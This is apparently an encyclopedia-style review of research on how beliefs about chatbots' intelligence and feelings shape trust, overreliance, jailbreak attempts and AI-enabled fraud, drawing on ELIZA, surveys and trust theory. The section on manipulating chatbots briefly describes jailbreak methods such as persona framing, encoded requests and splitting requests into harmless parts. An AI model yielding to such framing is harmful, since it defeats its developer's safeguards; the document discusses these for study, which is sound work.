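# How beliefs about chatbot intelligence affect trust, manipulation attempts and susceptibility to AI-enabled fraud

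## Beliefs about chatbots and the behaviours they may change

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. People disagree widely about how intelligent chatbots are and whether they have anything like a human mind. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and computer security study whether these beliefs change how likely people are to accept a chatbot's answers, try to manipulate it, or fall for fraud that uses AI.

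Most current chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) describes a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words based on statistical patterns in text. A large one has billions of adjustable numerical settings and is trained on hundreds of billions of words. The program writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers then train the model further so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text. Knowing how these models work isn't enough to tell how capable a given one is, which only testing can show.

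Until recently, only people produced long, original text that suited its context, so readers are used to treating such text as an expression of someone's beliefs and intentions. Descartes even held that using words aptly in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a humanlike mind in text when the evidence does not support it, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that users may respond this way even when they know they are dealing with a computer.

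### ELIZA

The first well-known case dates from 1966, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, in *ELIZA*, described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that conversed by typewriter. It searched each sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence against a template and rearranged the pieces. In "It seems that you hate me", the only words the template had to match were "you" and "me". The program dropped the opening, swapped the pronouns and put a stock phrase in front, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

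ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words back as questions or prompts. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can seem ignorant without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that patients themselves contribute the background knowledge, insight and reasoning they attribute to the other party. Some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, recovered from Weizenbaum's archives and run with the 1966 script, reproduced the published conversation except in two places, which indicates that the transcript was genuine.

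Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told a story about ELIZA that people still repeat. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of the illusion of understanding, but he was guessing at her belief from her behaviour. Someone typing private things may want privacy from her employer whatever she thinks of the program.

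In 1976, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine). Shrager (2024) disagrees in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, attributing the illusion to interpretation, the ordinary process by which people give meaning to everything they meet. He argues that such mistakes are common and usually easy to correct. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper also allows for correction, since the speaker concludes that a partner is not so smart after all when the partner's replies become too hard to explain away.

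### Intelligence, experience and humanlike manner

"Thinking that a chatbot has a mind" covers several beliefs, and they need separate names.

Perceived intelligence is how much a person believes a system can reason, know, remember and plan, regardless of what it can actually do. For example, someone who asks a chatbot a tax question because she expects it to know the rules and apply them to her case has a high opinion of its intelligence, even if she doesn't think it can feel anything.

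Perceived experience is the extent to which a person believes a system can feel things such as pleasure, fear or guilt. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, an internal conversational system, was sentient, because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*.

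In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), participants rated from 1 to 100 how capable they thought ChatGPT was of each of twenty mental states. Ten were related to intelligence, such as reasoning, planning, memory and knowing, and ten to experience, such as happiness, fear, guilt and resentment.

Anthropomorphism is wider than either, because it covers attributing any human characteristic to something that is not human. People do this even with things that don't use language. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Anthropomorphism is the observer's response, which is distinct from humanlike design features such as a name, a voice, warmth or an informal tone. Users can anthropomorphise a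 system that has none of these features, and a designer can add a cheerful voice without changing what the system can do.

Much of the research on trust in machines has varied how humanlike a system's design is. But a humanlike feature such as a friendly voice may make a system seem more intelligent, more capable of feeling, or both. If people then follow its advice more often, the result does not show which belief was responsible. Colombatto and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies.

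A belief about a chatbot's intelligence is inflated when it exceeds what the system can do at that date. The same rating of 80 out of 100 for planning might have been far too high for a chatbot of early 2023 and about right for one of late 2026. A study that found inflated beliefs in 2023 therefore remains evidence about people in 2023. Outdated beliefs can also be too low. Shrager wrote in April 2024 that language models become essentially as lost as ELIZA once a conversation takes a new direction, and anyone who still thinks so today underestimates them. The word "inflated" is harder to apply to perceived experience, because researchers still dispute whether any current system is conscious. A questionnaire can measure how much feeling people attribute to a chatbot, but there is no agreed true value to compare it with.

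### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to serve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Perceived intelligence is one of the beliefs that start this sequence.

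Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A student who is short of time may copy a chatbot's essay without trusting it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing what people do, and neither measure can replace the other.

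Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist; a language model had generated them. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting output that is right. Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how accurate it is. (Lee and See use the word for the match between trust and capability, which is the same idea one step earlier in their sequence.)

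A study can easily measure the wrong thing, as an invented example shows. A user answers 100 questions with the help of a chatbot that is right on 70 of them. The user "follows" the chatbot when their final answer is the same as the chatbot's.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| User follows the chatbot | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| User rejects the chatbot's answer | 7 | 6 | 13 |
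| Share followed | 90% | 80% | 87% |

The user's overreliance is 80%, because she followed 24 of the chatbot's 30 wrong answers. The 87% in the last column is what *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction, which combines good decisions with bad ones. Another user who followed all 70 right answers and 17 wrong ones would also have an agreement fraction of 87%, but her overreliance would be 57% (17 of 30). If every question has only two options, the first user would get 69 answers right, one fewer than if she had always copied the chatbot, and the second would get 83.

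Relying on a chatbot as often as it is right does not solve this. The first user relies on the chatbot too much, following it 87% of the time when it is right only 70% of the time. But someone who followed it on a random 70 out of 100 questions would match its accuracy and could still expect to accept 21 of the 30 wrong answers. People need to tell right answers from wrong ones to be protected. The first user barely does this, since she follows 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

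Researchers also disagree about which cases should count as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter rule, taken from Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the user first answered correctly and then changed the answer after seeing wrong advice. To apply this rule, participants must answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again, as they do in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Suppose that each question in the example had two options and that, of the 30 questions the chatbot got wrong, the first user initially got 12 right. On the other 18, she already had the chatbot's wrong answer and kept it. Only 6 of her 24 errors were therefore switches, so the strict measure gives 6 out of 12, or 50%.

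Both figures are correct, but the 80% includes errors that a check would have caught, while the 50% counts only the damage the advice did. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour, and comparing them is of little use without knowing which rule each applied. Both figures measure outcomes, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that outcome measures cannot distinguish people who weighed the advice from people who complied blindly.

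### Manipulating chatbots, and fraud that uses AI

A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to get a model to produce what its developer designed it to refuse. One method is persona framing, in which the user assigns the model a character, such as a villain in a novel, in the hope that it will not refuse while playing that character. A user may try this because she thinks of the chatbot as a sort of person who can be persuaded, or simply because she read online that the trick works, so the attempt alone does not show what she believes about the chatbot.

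Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, money or access. Phishing is social engineering by message, typically an email with a link to a fake login page. Generic phishing sends the same text to many people, while spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. The usual measure of success is the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link. A click does not always lead to harm, since the recipient may still close the page without typing a password.

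### What would show that belief is the cause

We need evidence on whether believing a chatbot is more intelligent, or more able to feel, leads people to accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones, and whether it makes them more or less inclined to try to manipulate it. We also need to know whether beliefs about what AI can do make people easier to defraud. The direction of these effects is hard to predict, especially for fraud. Someone who overestimates AI may hand her savings to a supposed AI trading system, but she may also be at risk if she underestimates it, because she may trust a well-informed personal message that she thinks no machine could have written.

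To test whether a belief about a chatbot changes behaviour, an experimenter must change the belief, keep the chatbot the same and measure what people do. In such a belief manipulation, a researcher might tell a random half of the participants that a chatbot is an advanced reasoning system, tell the rest that it is a simple program, and give everyone identical answers. If the first group follows more wrong answers, the description caused the difference. To attribute the difference to beliefs about intelligence, the researcher must also ask participants what they thought of the system, because the description can fail to convince them or can change perceived experience along with perceived intelligence.

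In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed experiments with ELIZA but never ran them. He asked what role "the initial instruction to the subject" plays, and what people come to believe about a conversation partner they know is a machine. Shrager argues that ELIZA was meant from the start as a platform for such research. He also quotes researchers in Boston who valued the program because it stabilised one side of a conversation, which such experiments require.

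The same standard applies to the other two behaviours. For jailbreaks, the researcher would vary what people believe about a single model and count how often they try to jailbreak it. For fraud, the researcher would vary what people believe about AI, send everyone the same message and count the clicks. An experiment that compares phishing emails written by AI with ones written by people varies the message rather than beliefs about AI, so it can show that AI makes fraud more effective but not that those beliefs played a part.

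A survey can show how common a belief is and whether it goes together with trust or use, but not whether the belief causes them. People who have had good advice from a chatbot may think better of it afterwards, and a trusting disposition may produce both. Colombatto and colleagues told every participant that ChatGPT had produced the advice, although it came from earlier participants' answers, and recorded whether people switched their answers. Their study lies between a survey and a full test because they controlled the advice and observed behaviour, but measured participants' existing beliefs without changing them.

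Experiments can establish a cause, but usually in short tasks where mistakes have minor consequences. In field studies, researchers observe people at work or at home, where mistakes have real consequences, and they can also assign treatments at random in those settings. However, they often haven't asked participants what they believe about chatbots.

A case report can show that something is possible and describe how it happened, which is useful for new kinds of fraud that researchers have not thought to test. It cannot give a rate, because nobody counts the people who received the same approach and ignored it. Collections of cases have the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had three language models label those that involved overreliance, accepting a label only when all three agreed. The number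 of such incidents rose as AI spread, but the count cannot show how much of the rise came from more use, more reporting or worse judgement.

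## Theories linking beliefs about a machine to trust and manipulation

One theory holds that people respond socially to a chatbot's fluent, polite language whatever they think the chatbot is. Other theories hold that people's beliefs about a chatbot determine how much they trust it and how they are willing to treat it.

### Automatic social responses

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. Participants used gender stereotypes, showed politeness and returned favours. The article calls this behaviour mindless because a social cue triggers a habit learned with people, and the person doesn't stop to ask whether it suits a machine. Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results, and that people can respond this way without believing that the computer has a mind.

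The Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory holds that people automatically respond to computers as they do to other people. Heyselaar (2023) explains the reasoning in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. For most of human history, only living things, and mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to it. Computers arrived too recently for people to have evolved a different reaction to them. If this is right, experience with computers should not weaken the social response.

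Heyselaar repeated a 1994 experiment on whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one next door. In the original study, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if people were being polite to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar's 132 participants gave an average of 5.7 in both cases. Heyselaar suggests that the effect holds only for new technology, but acknowledges that participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data.

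Chatbots give much richer social cues than a desktop computer that calls itself "this computer", so the failed replication doesn't settle how people respond to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots, partly because they are still new. Macrine (2026) goes further in *The Embodied Hijack*, predicting that people will respond to a system as they would to a human when it gives signals such as fluent and responsive conversation, regardless of what they believe about it or how new it is. If so, telling people that a chatbot is only a program would do little to change their responses, and designers would have to change how it talks.

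Instructions can affect how people respond even to a plain computer. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discussed them with a computer and then ranked them again. The computer's ranking differed from each student's own by a fixed rule. Students who were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer moved closer to its ranking and rated the same information more highly. Calling the student and computer the "blue team" had no effect. The evaluation instructions changed how much students thought they depended on the computer, which is a different belief from how intelligent they thought it was.

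### Why people see a mind, and what kind of mind

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three causes of anthropomorphism, summarised in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*. First, people use what they know about humans to interpret unfamiliar things, and a humanlike appearance or way of speaking brings that knowledge to mind. Second, they want to understand and predict what is around them, so they tend to attribute intentions to things that behave erratically. Third, they want company, which should make lonely people anthropomorphise more. The theory therefore predicts that two people will see the same chatbot differently, whereas the early work on social responses claimed to describe everyone.

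The theory needs a further assumption to link anthropomorphism to trust, because seeing a chatbot as humanlike could raise or lower trust in it. Under the theory, erratic answers should make a chatbot seem more humanlike, but they also give users good reason to trust it less.

People can also attribute different qualities to a machine based on the same behaviour. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, imagine a robot that moves away when someone approaches. One observer may think it is frightened, and another may think it is politely giving way. Someone who knows how engineers design robots may see its eyes as a device for putting people at ease and attribute no feelings to it.

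People also attribute minds playfully, as they do with characters in a novel. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes these attributions from sincere ones, which the person would still endorse after thinking about them. He adds that the line is often blurred and that some users may not know which kind they are making. Pleading with a chatbot or calling it "my friend" therefore does not show that a user believes it can feel.

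Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, found that people judge minds along two dimensions, Experience and Agency, rather than simply as greater or lesser. In 2,399 online surveys, people compared pairs of characters drawn from a set of thirteen, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. One survey might ask which of each pair was better able to feel pain, and another which was better able to plan. The two dimensions emerged from ratings of eighteen capacities. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while Agency included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. Agency is close to perceived intelligence, but broader because it includes self-control and morality.

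The two dimensions correlated with different moral judgements. People expected to find it more painful to harm characters rated higher on Experience (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), but the correlation with Agency was only 0.26. They thought characters rated higher on Agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death (0.82), but the correlation with Experience was only 0.22. These figures compare thirteen characters, so they do not show that people who attribute more feeling to a chatbot will treat it better than people who attribute less, which is what matters for manipulation.

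### From perceived ability to trust

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

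People's trust in a chatbot can be about right on average without distinguishing the tasks it does well from those it does badly. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in capability, and "functional specificity" for how far people tie trust to particular functions. The belief that "this chatbot is very intelligent" has almost no functional specificity. Someone who holds it has as much reason to accept a citation to an obscure court case as a summary of a letter, although the chatbot may be much better at one than the other. A general rise in perceived intelligence should therefore increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

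In persuasion research, a source is credible when its audience thinks it both knows the truth and will tell it. Perceived intelligence affects only the first belief. Someone who considers a chatbot brilliant but thinks its owner built it to sell her things has a reason to resist its advice, because it may be good at persuading her.

Studies appear to disagree on whether people prefer advice from machines or from other people. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they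 thought it came from people (a "weight on advice" of 0.45 and 0.30). Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end at 152 if told the advice came from an algorithm and 149 if told it came from people. Because the advice was nearly correct, relying on it more made people more accurate.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people become less willing to use a formula after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 participants forecast business students' performance and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical formula's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw fifteen of the formula's forecasts next to the true results. Average confidence in the formula was 3.04 out of 5 among participants who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the formula's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower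 participants' confidence in themselves. Most of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the formula do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who had seen the formula do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

Logg and colleagues point out that these results are compatible, because participants who had not seen the formula perform chose it more often than the human forecaster. People seem to start with high expectations of machines and lower them sharply after seeing an error. But participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues learned the true result after every forecast, while a chatbot's user often never learns that an answer was wrong and so may never lower their expectations.

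Reviews of many experiments find that people's attitudes to AI depend on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the context. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not require personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, more than 160 studies fitted this pattern. Coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each context, so the result compares kinds of task and does not show how an individual participant's beliefs affected their preference.

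### When following an adviser costs accuracy

A small calculation shows when an inflated belief does harm. Suppose that a question has two options, that a person is right with probability *s* and an adviser with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the adviser is right is *a*(1 − *s*), and the probability that only the person is right is *s*(1 − *a*). When they disagree, the adviser is therefore right with probability

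*a*(1 − *s*) / [*a*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *a*)]

This is more than one half whenever *a* is greater than *s*. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible, and knows nothing else about the question, should follow whichever of the two is more accurate overall.

Take a person who is right 60% of the time and a chatbot that is right 55% of the time but that she believes is right 85% of the time. Over 1,000 questions:

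| | True accuracy (55%) | Believed accuracy (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 490 | 430 |
| Chatbot is right | 220 (45%) | 340 (79%) |
| Person is right | 270 (55%) | 90 (21%) |

Switching to the chatbot's answer seems sensible to her because she expects it to be right in 79% of disagreements, but it is right in only 45%. If she always switches, her accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. She also sees less reason to check, since she expects a check to show that the chatbot was wrong in 21% of disagreements, when the real figure is 55%. Without feedback, she will not easily notice the mistake, because in 100 questions she would disagree with the chatbot about 49 times instead of the 43 she expects.

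An inflated belief lowers her accuracy here only because the chatbot is worse than she is and she thinks it is better. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, she would gain by following it, even if she believed it was right 99% of the time. But if she believed it was right only 50% of the time, she would keep her own answers and be right 30 percentage points less often than if she had followed it. As chatbots improve, underestimating them reduces accuracy more than overestimating them does on more and more questions.

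The formula assumes that the person's and the chatbot's errors are independent, which is false if people and chatbots share misconceptions. If both were right on 45% of the questions in the example, instead of the 33% that independence implies, the chatbot would be right in only 40% of disagreements. The formula also assumes two options. With more, both can be wrong when they disagree. A person who can tell which questions she is good at should compare *a* and *s* for each kind of question, which makes Lee and See's concept of specificity useful here. The formula is a standard for good decisions, not a description of what people do. In the weight-guessing experiment, most people moved only part of the way towards the advice.

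### The person who attacks

People who see a chatbot as humanlike have a reason to try what works on people, such as flattery, pleading or an invented emergency, while those who see it as a machine are more likely to look for technical tricks, such as writing a request in code or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Beliefs might therefore affect how people try to jailbreak a chatbot more than how often they try. But the method is weak evidence of the belief, because an attacker who sees the chatbot as a machine may still expect persuasion to work on a program trained on human writing.

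Guilt could affect whether people try to manipulate a chatbot. If people avoid harming things that can feel, as the survey by Gray and colleagues suggests, then those who believe a chatbot has no feelings should have one less reason not to deceive it. Games in which people can exploit a machine for money test this more directly. The effect of perceived intelligence is less clear, because it may deter attackers who expect the chatbot to detect the trick and attract those who want a challenge.

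The theory of automatic social responses predicts that even people who are sure a chatbot feels nothing will show it some restraint, but it may also predict hostility. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier, and found evidence of retaliation. By the same logic, a chatbot's refusal might provoke a user into attacking it. The restraint may also be weak, because in *One size fits all?* people did not treat robots as considerately as they treated humans.

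### Three routes to fraud

None of these theories deals with fraud, so applying them to it requires inference. Beliefs about AI could make a person easier to defraud in three ways.

A user may trust a chatbot that deceives her, such as one a criminal runs as a financial adviser or companion. If she thinks it is highly intelligent, its advice will seem more expert. Its warmth and small favours may also persuade her to hand over money or personal details, even if she knows it is a program.

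She may trust a fraud because it claims to use AI, whether or not it contains any. She judges a supposed AI trading system by her opinion of AI in general instead of evidence about the product, so she assumes a high value of *a*. People may also prefer AI for predicting prices because the task seems to call for calculation more than personal treatment. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that a visible loss would quickly destroy her confidence, which gives the fraudster a reason to show her invented profits.

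A person may also misjudge whether a message came from AI. She may trust a personal message because she thinks no machine could have written it, or dismiss a real warning from her bank because it sounds machine-written. Either mistake harms her only if she treats authorship as a test of honesty. Authorship doesn't show whether a message is honest, since people write fraudulent messages and honest companies use AI.

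Overestimating AI could raise some of these risks and lower others. These effects could cancel out, so a study that measured only total fraud losses might find no link between beliefs and losses even if beliefs affected each risk.

### Predictions

Several of the predictions conflict, so experiments can tell the theories apart.

| Basis | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
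| Nass and Moon; Macrine | A chatbot's social cues change how people respond; descriptions of what it is change little | The same chatbot gets very different responses under different descriptions |
| Epley and colleagues | Lonely people, and people using an unpredictable chatbot, anthropomorphise more | Neither loneliness nor unpredictability makes a difference |
| Gray and colleagues | People exploit a chatbot less if they think it can feel; perceived intelligence matters less | Changing perceived experience leaves exploitation the same |
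| Lee and See | A general belief that a chatbot is intelligent increases reliance on right and wrong answers alike | Reliance rises only on right answers |
| Source credibility | Perceived intelligence increases reliance only when people also think the chatbot honest | People follow a clever chatbot just as much when they think it dishonest |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | A visible error reduces reliance on a chatbot more than on a person who makes the same error | Reliance falls equally for both |
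| Logg and colleagues | Identical advice has more influence when people think it comes from AI | The label makes no difference, or the human label has more influence |
| Decision model | Raising belief in a chatbot lowers accuracy if it is worse than the user and raises accuracy if it is better | Accuracy stays the same or moves the other way |
| Fraud by chatbot | People who think chatbots more intelligent give a deceptive one more money or information | Perceived intelligence makes no difference, or protects people |
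| Fraud that claims to use AI | The same false offer attracts more people when it mentions AI | Mentioning AI has no effect or puts people off |
| Misjudged authorship | People who underestimate AI's writing fall for more tailored messages | Beliefs about AI's writing do not predict who falls for them |

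## Surveys: how intelligent people think chatbots are, and whether belief predicts reliance

Chatbot users generally say that chatbots are intelligent, but in most surveys fewer of them say that chatbots have feelings. People who rate a chatbot's intelligence higher also tend to take more of its advice, though surveys cannot show that the belief causes them to do so.

### National surveys of chatbot users

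Elon University's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American adults who used language models. Of these users, 49% said the models were smarter than they were (26% a lot smarter, 23% a little smarter). Another 18% said the models were about as smart, 20% said less smart and 14% did not know. The margin of error was about five percentage points.

Fewer respondents saw signs of feeling than of reasoning. While 69% said the model they used most showed a capacity to think and reason at least a small amount of the time, only 11% said it ever seemed to express sadness. Of the half of the sample asked about empathy, 22% said the model ever seemed to express it. These questions were about how the model acted, so someone could answer yes without believing that it really reasoned or felt anything.

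For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2026 who had used AI for a social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. This broad definition covered amusement, companionship and relationship advice, and 27% of adult internet users met it. Of those surveyed, 54% said AI was smarter than they were, including 32% who said it was a lot smarter.

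The two surveys covered different groups of people, so the difference between 49% and 54% does not show that perceived intelligence rose. The figure for thinking and reasoning was lower in the second survey, at 60% in 2026 compared with 69% in 2025, but the wording had changed. The 2025 question was whether a model acted as if it could think and reason, while the 2026 question was whether AI has that capacity, which is a stronger claim.

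People's answers to whether AI is "smarter than you" also depend on what they think of themselves. In 2026, 59% of respondents without a four-year degree said AI was smarter than they were, compared with 47% of graduates. Yet graduates were more likely to trust AI's information and advice "completely" or "quite a lot" (51% compared with 43%). People with a low opinion of their own knowledge can think AI is smarter than they are without expecting it to be accurate.

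Both trust and belief in AI's abilities were more common among people who used AI more:

| Share of respondents in 2026 who | Low use | Moderate use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| say AI is smarter than they are | 35% | 52% | 64% |
| agree that AI can think and reason | 33% | 54% | 76% |
| agree that AI cares about their well-being | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| trust its information completely or quite a lot | 11% | 38% | 66% |

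People who think AI is smart may use it more, and using it more may also lead people to think it is smart. Heavy users were also much more likely to think AI cares about them. The table therefore can't show whether trust is associated with perceived intelligence, perceived experience or simply use.

Some people also confide in AI without strongly trusting it. In the same survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% strongly trusted that their conversations were private, so at least 8% of respondents must have confided in AI without that strong trust.

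In the 2025 survey, 23% of the 261 people who answered a question about harm said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a model. This figure leaves out mistakes that people never noticed, and it covers all users, regardless of how intelligent they thought the model was.

### Ratings and unprompted remarks in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot and then rate it. The study ran from August to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Participants chatted in their own languages for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew they were talking to AI, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics.

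Afterwards, 90% of participants rated the chatbot as intelligent, 78% as empathetic, 75% as conscious and 68% as humanlike. These shares combine the top two points of a five-point scale, so the 90% includes people who found it only "somewhat" intelligent.

The countries fell into two clusters. On a scale from 1 ("completely machine-like") to 5 ("completely humanlike"), the average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of this gap may exist because respondents in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than in others. Ratings did not differ significantly by gender or by how much people had used AI. They rose with age up to about 50 and then fell.

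Participants also described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not human. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 23% its response speed. Only 8.8% mentioned intelligence. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although three quarters of participants called the chatbot conscious when asked to rate it on a scale. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that the scales may have prompted those ratings.

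The low figure for intelligence does not contradict the 90%, because the question was about what seemed human, and someone who assumes computers are clever has no reason to list intelligence as a human trait. The counts are approximate. A language model sorted the answers into 38 themes, and two researchers who sorted a sample of 100 by hand often disagreed (their average agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sorting errors could change the order of the most common themes, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 32% and less than 0.5%.

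At almost the same time, in July and August 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 American adults a different question about consciousness and got a very different answer. Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). The average rating was 21.5, but 43% chose the lowest rating and half chose 6 or below.

The samples came from different countries, and only participants in the ten-country study had just finished a friendly conversation with the system. The questions' wording and response scales probably matter too. People can call a chatbot "conscious" to mean that it is alert and follows what they say, but that is a less natural reading of "conscious experiences". Someone who sees only a slight chance of consciousness can choose 6 on a scale of 100, but a five-point scale has no equivalent.

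Colombatto and Fleming had asked a representative sample the same question in July 2023 and published the results in 2024. In that survey, 33% gave the lowest rating and the average was 25.6. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that ratings had dropped by 2024 because the samples differed rather than because people changed their minds. In the earlier survey, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, so growing use should have raised the ratings.

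### Metaphors for AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...", which let them describe AI in their own words without being offered an answer. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. People most often compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Other comparisons included a teacher, a child, a genie, a god and a thief.

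The researchers used language models to score each answer. To measure anthropomorphism, they compared how likely "he" or "she" was in a sentence with how likely "it" was. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so an answer comparing AI to a teacher scores as humanlike. For warmth and competence, they measured how close each answer's meaning was to lists of words for qualities such as kindness or ability.

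Over the period, humanlike metaphors for AI became 34% more common among Americans and the average warmth score rose by 41%, but the competence score fell by 8%. Within individual answers, humanlikeness and competence were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07). Asking people only how humanlike they find AI will therefore reveal little about how intelligent they think it is.

People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warmer and more competent tended to trust it more. Those whose metaphors portrayed it as more humanlike also tended to trust it more, but this link was weaker. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%.

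It helps to keep the scores for warmth, competence and humanlikeness separate, because a group can describe AI as more competent but less humanlike. Men did so, and also described AI as warmer and trusted it more than other participants did. Older people also trusted AI more than younger people did, but their metaphors portrayed it as more humanlike and less competent.

The scores measure beliefs only indirectly, through people's words, and they can be wrong. For example, the method counted "It grinds my gears" as a warm description of AI. Cheng and colleagues also asked for the metaphor before asking about trust, so thinking of AI as a friend or a thief may have influenced those answers.

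### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

The studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. However, 64% of 301 online participants predicted that people who know more would be keener.

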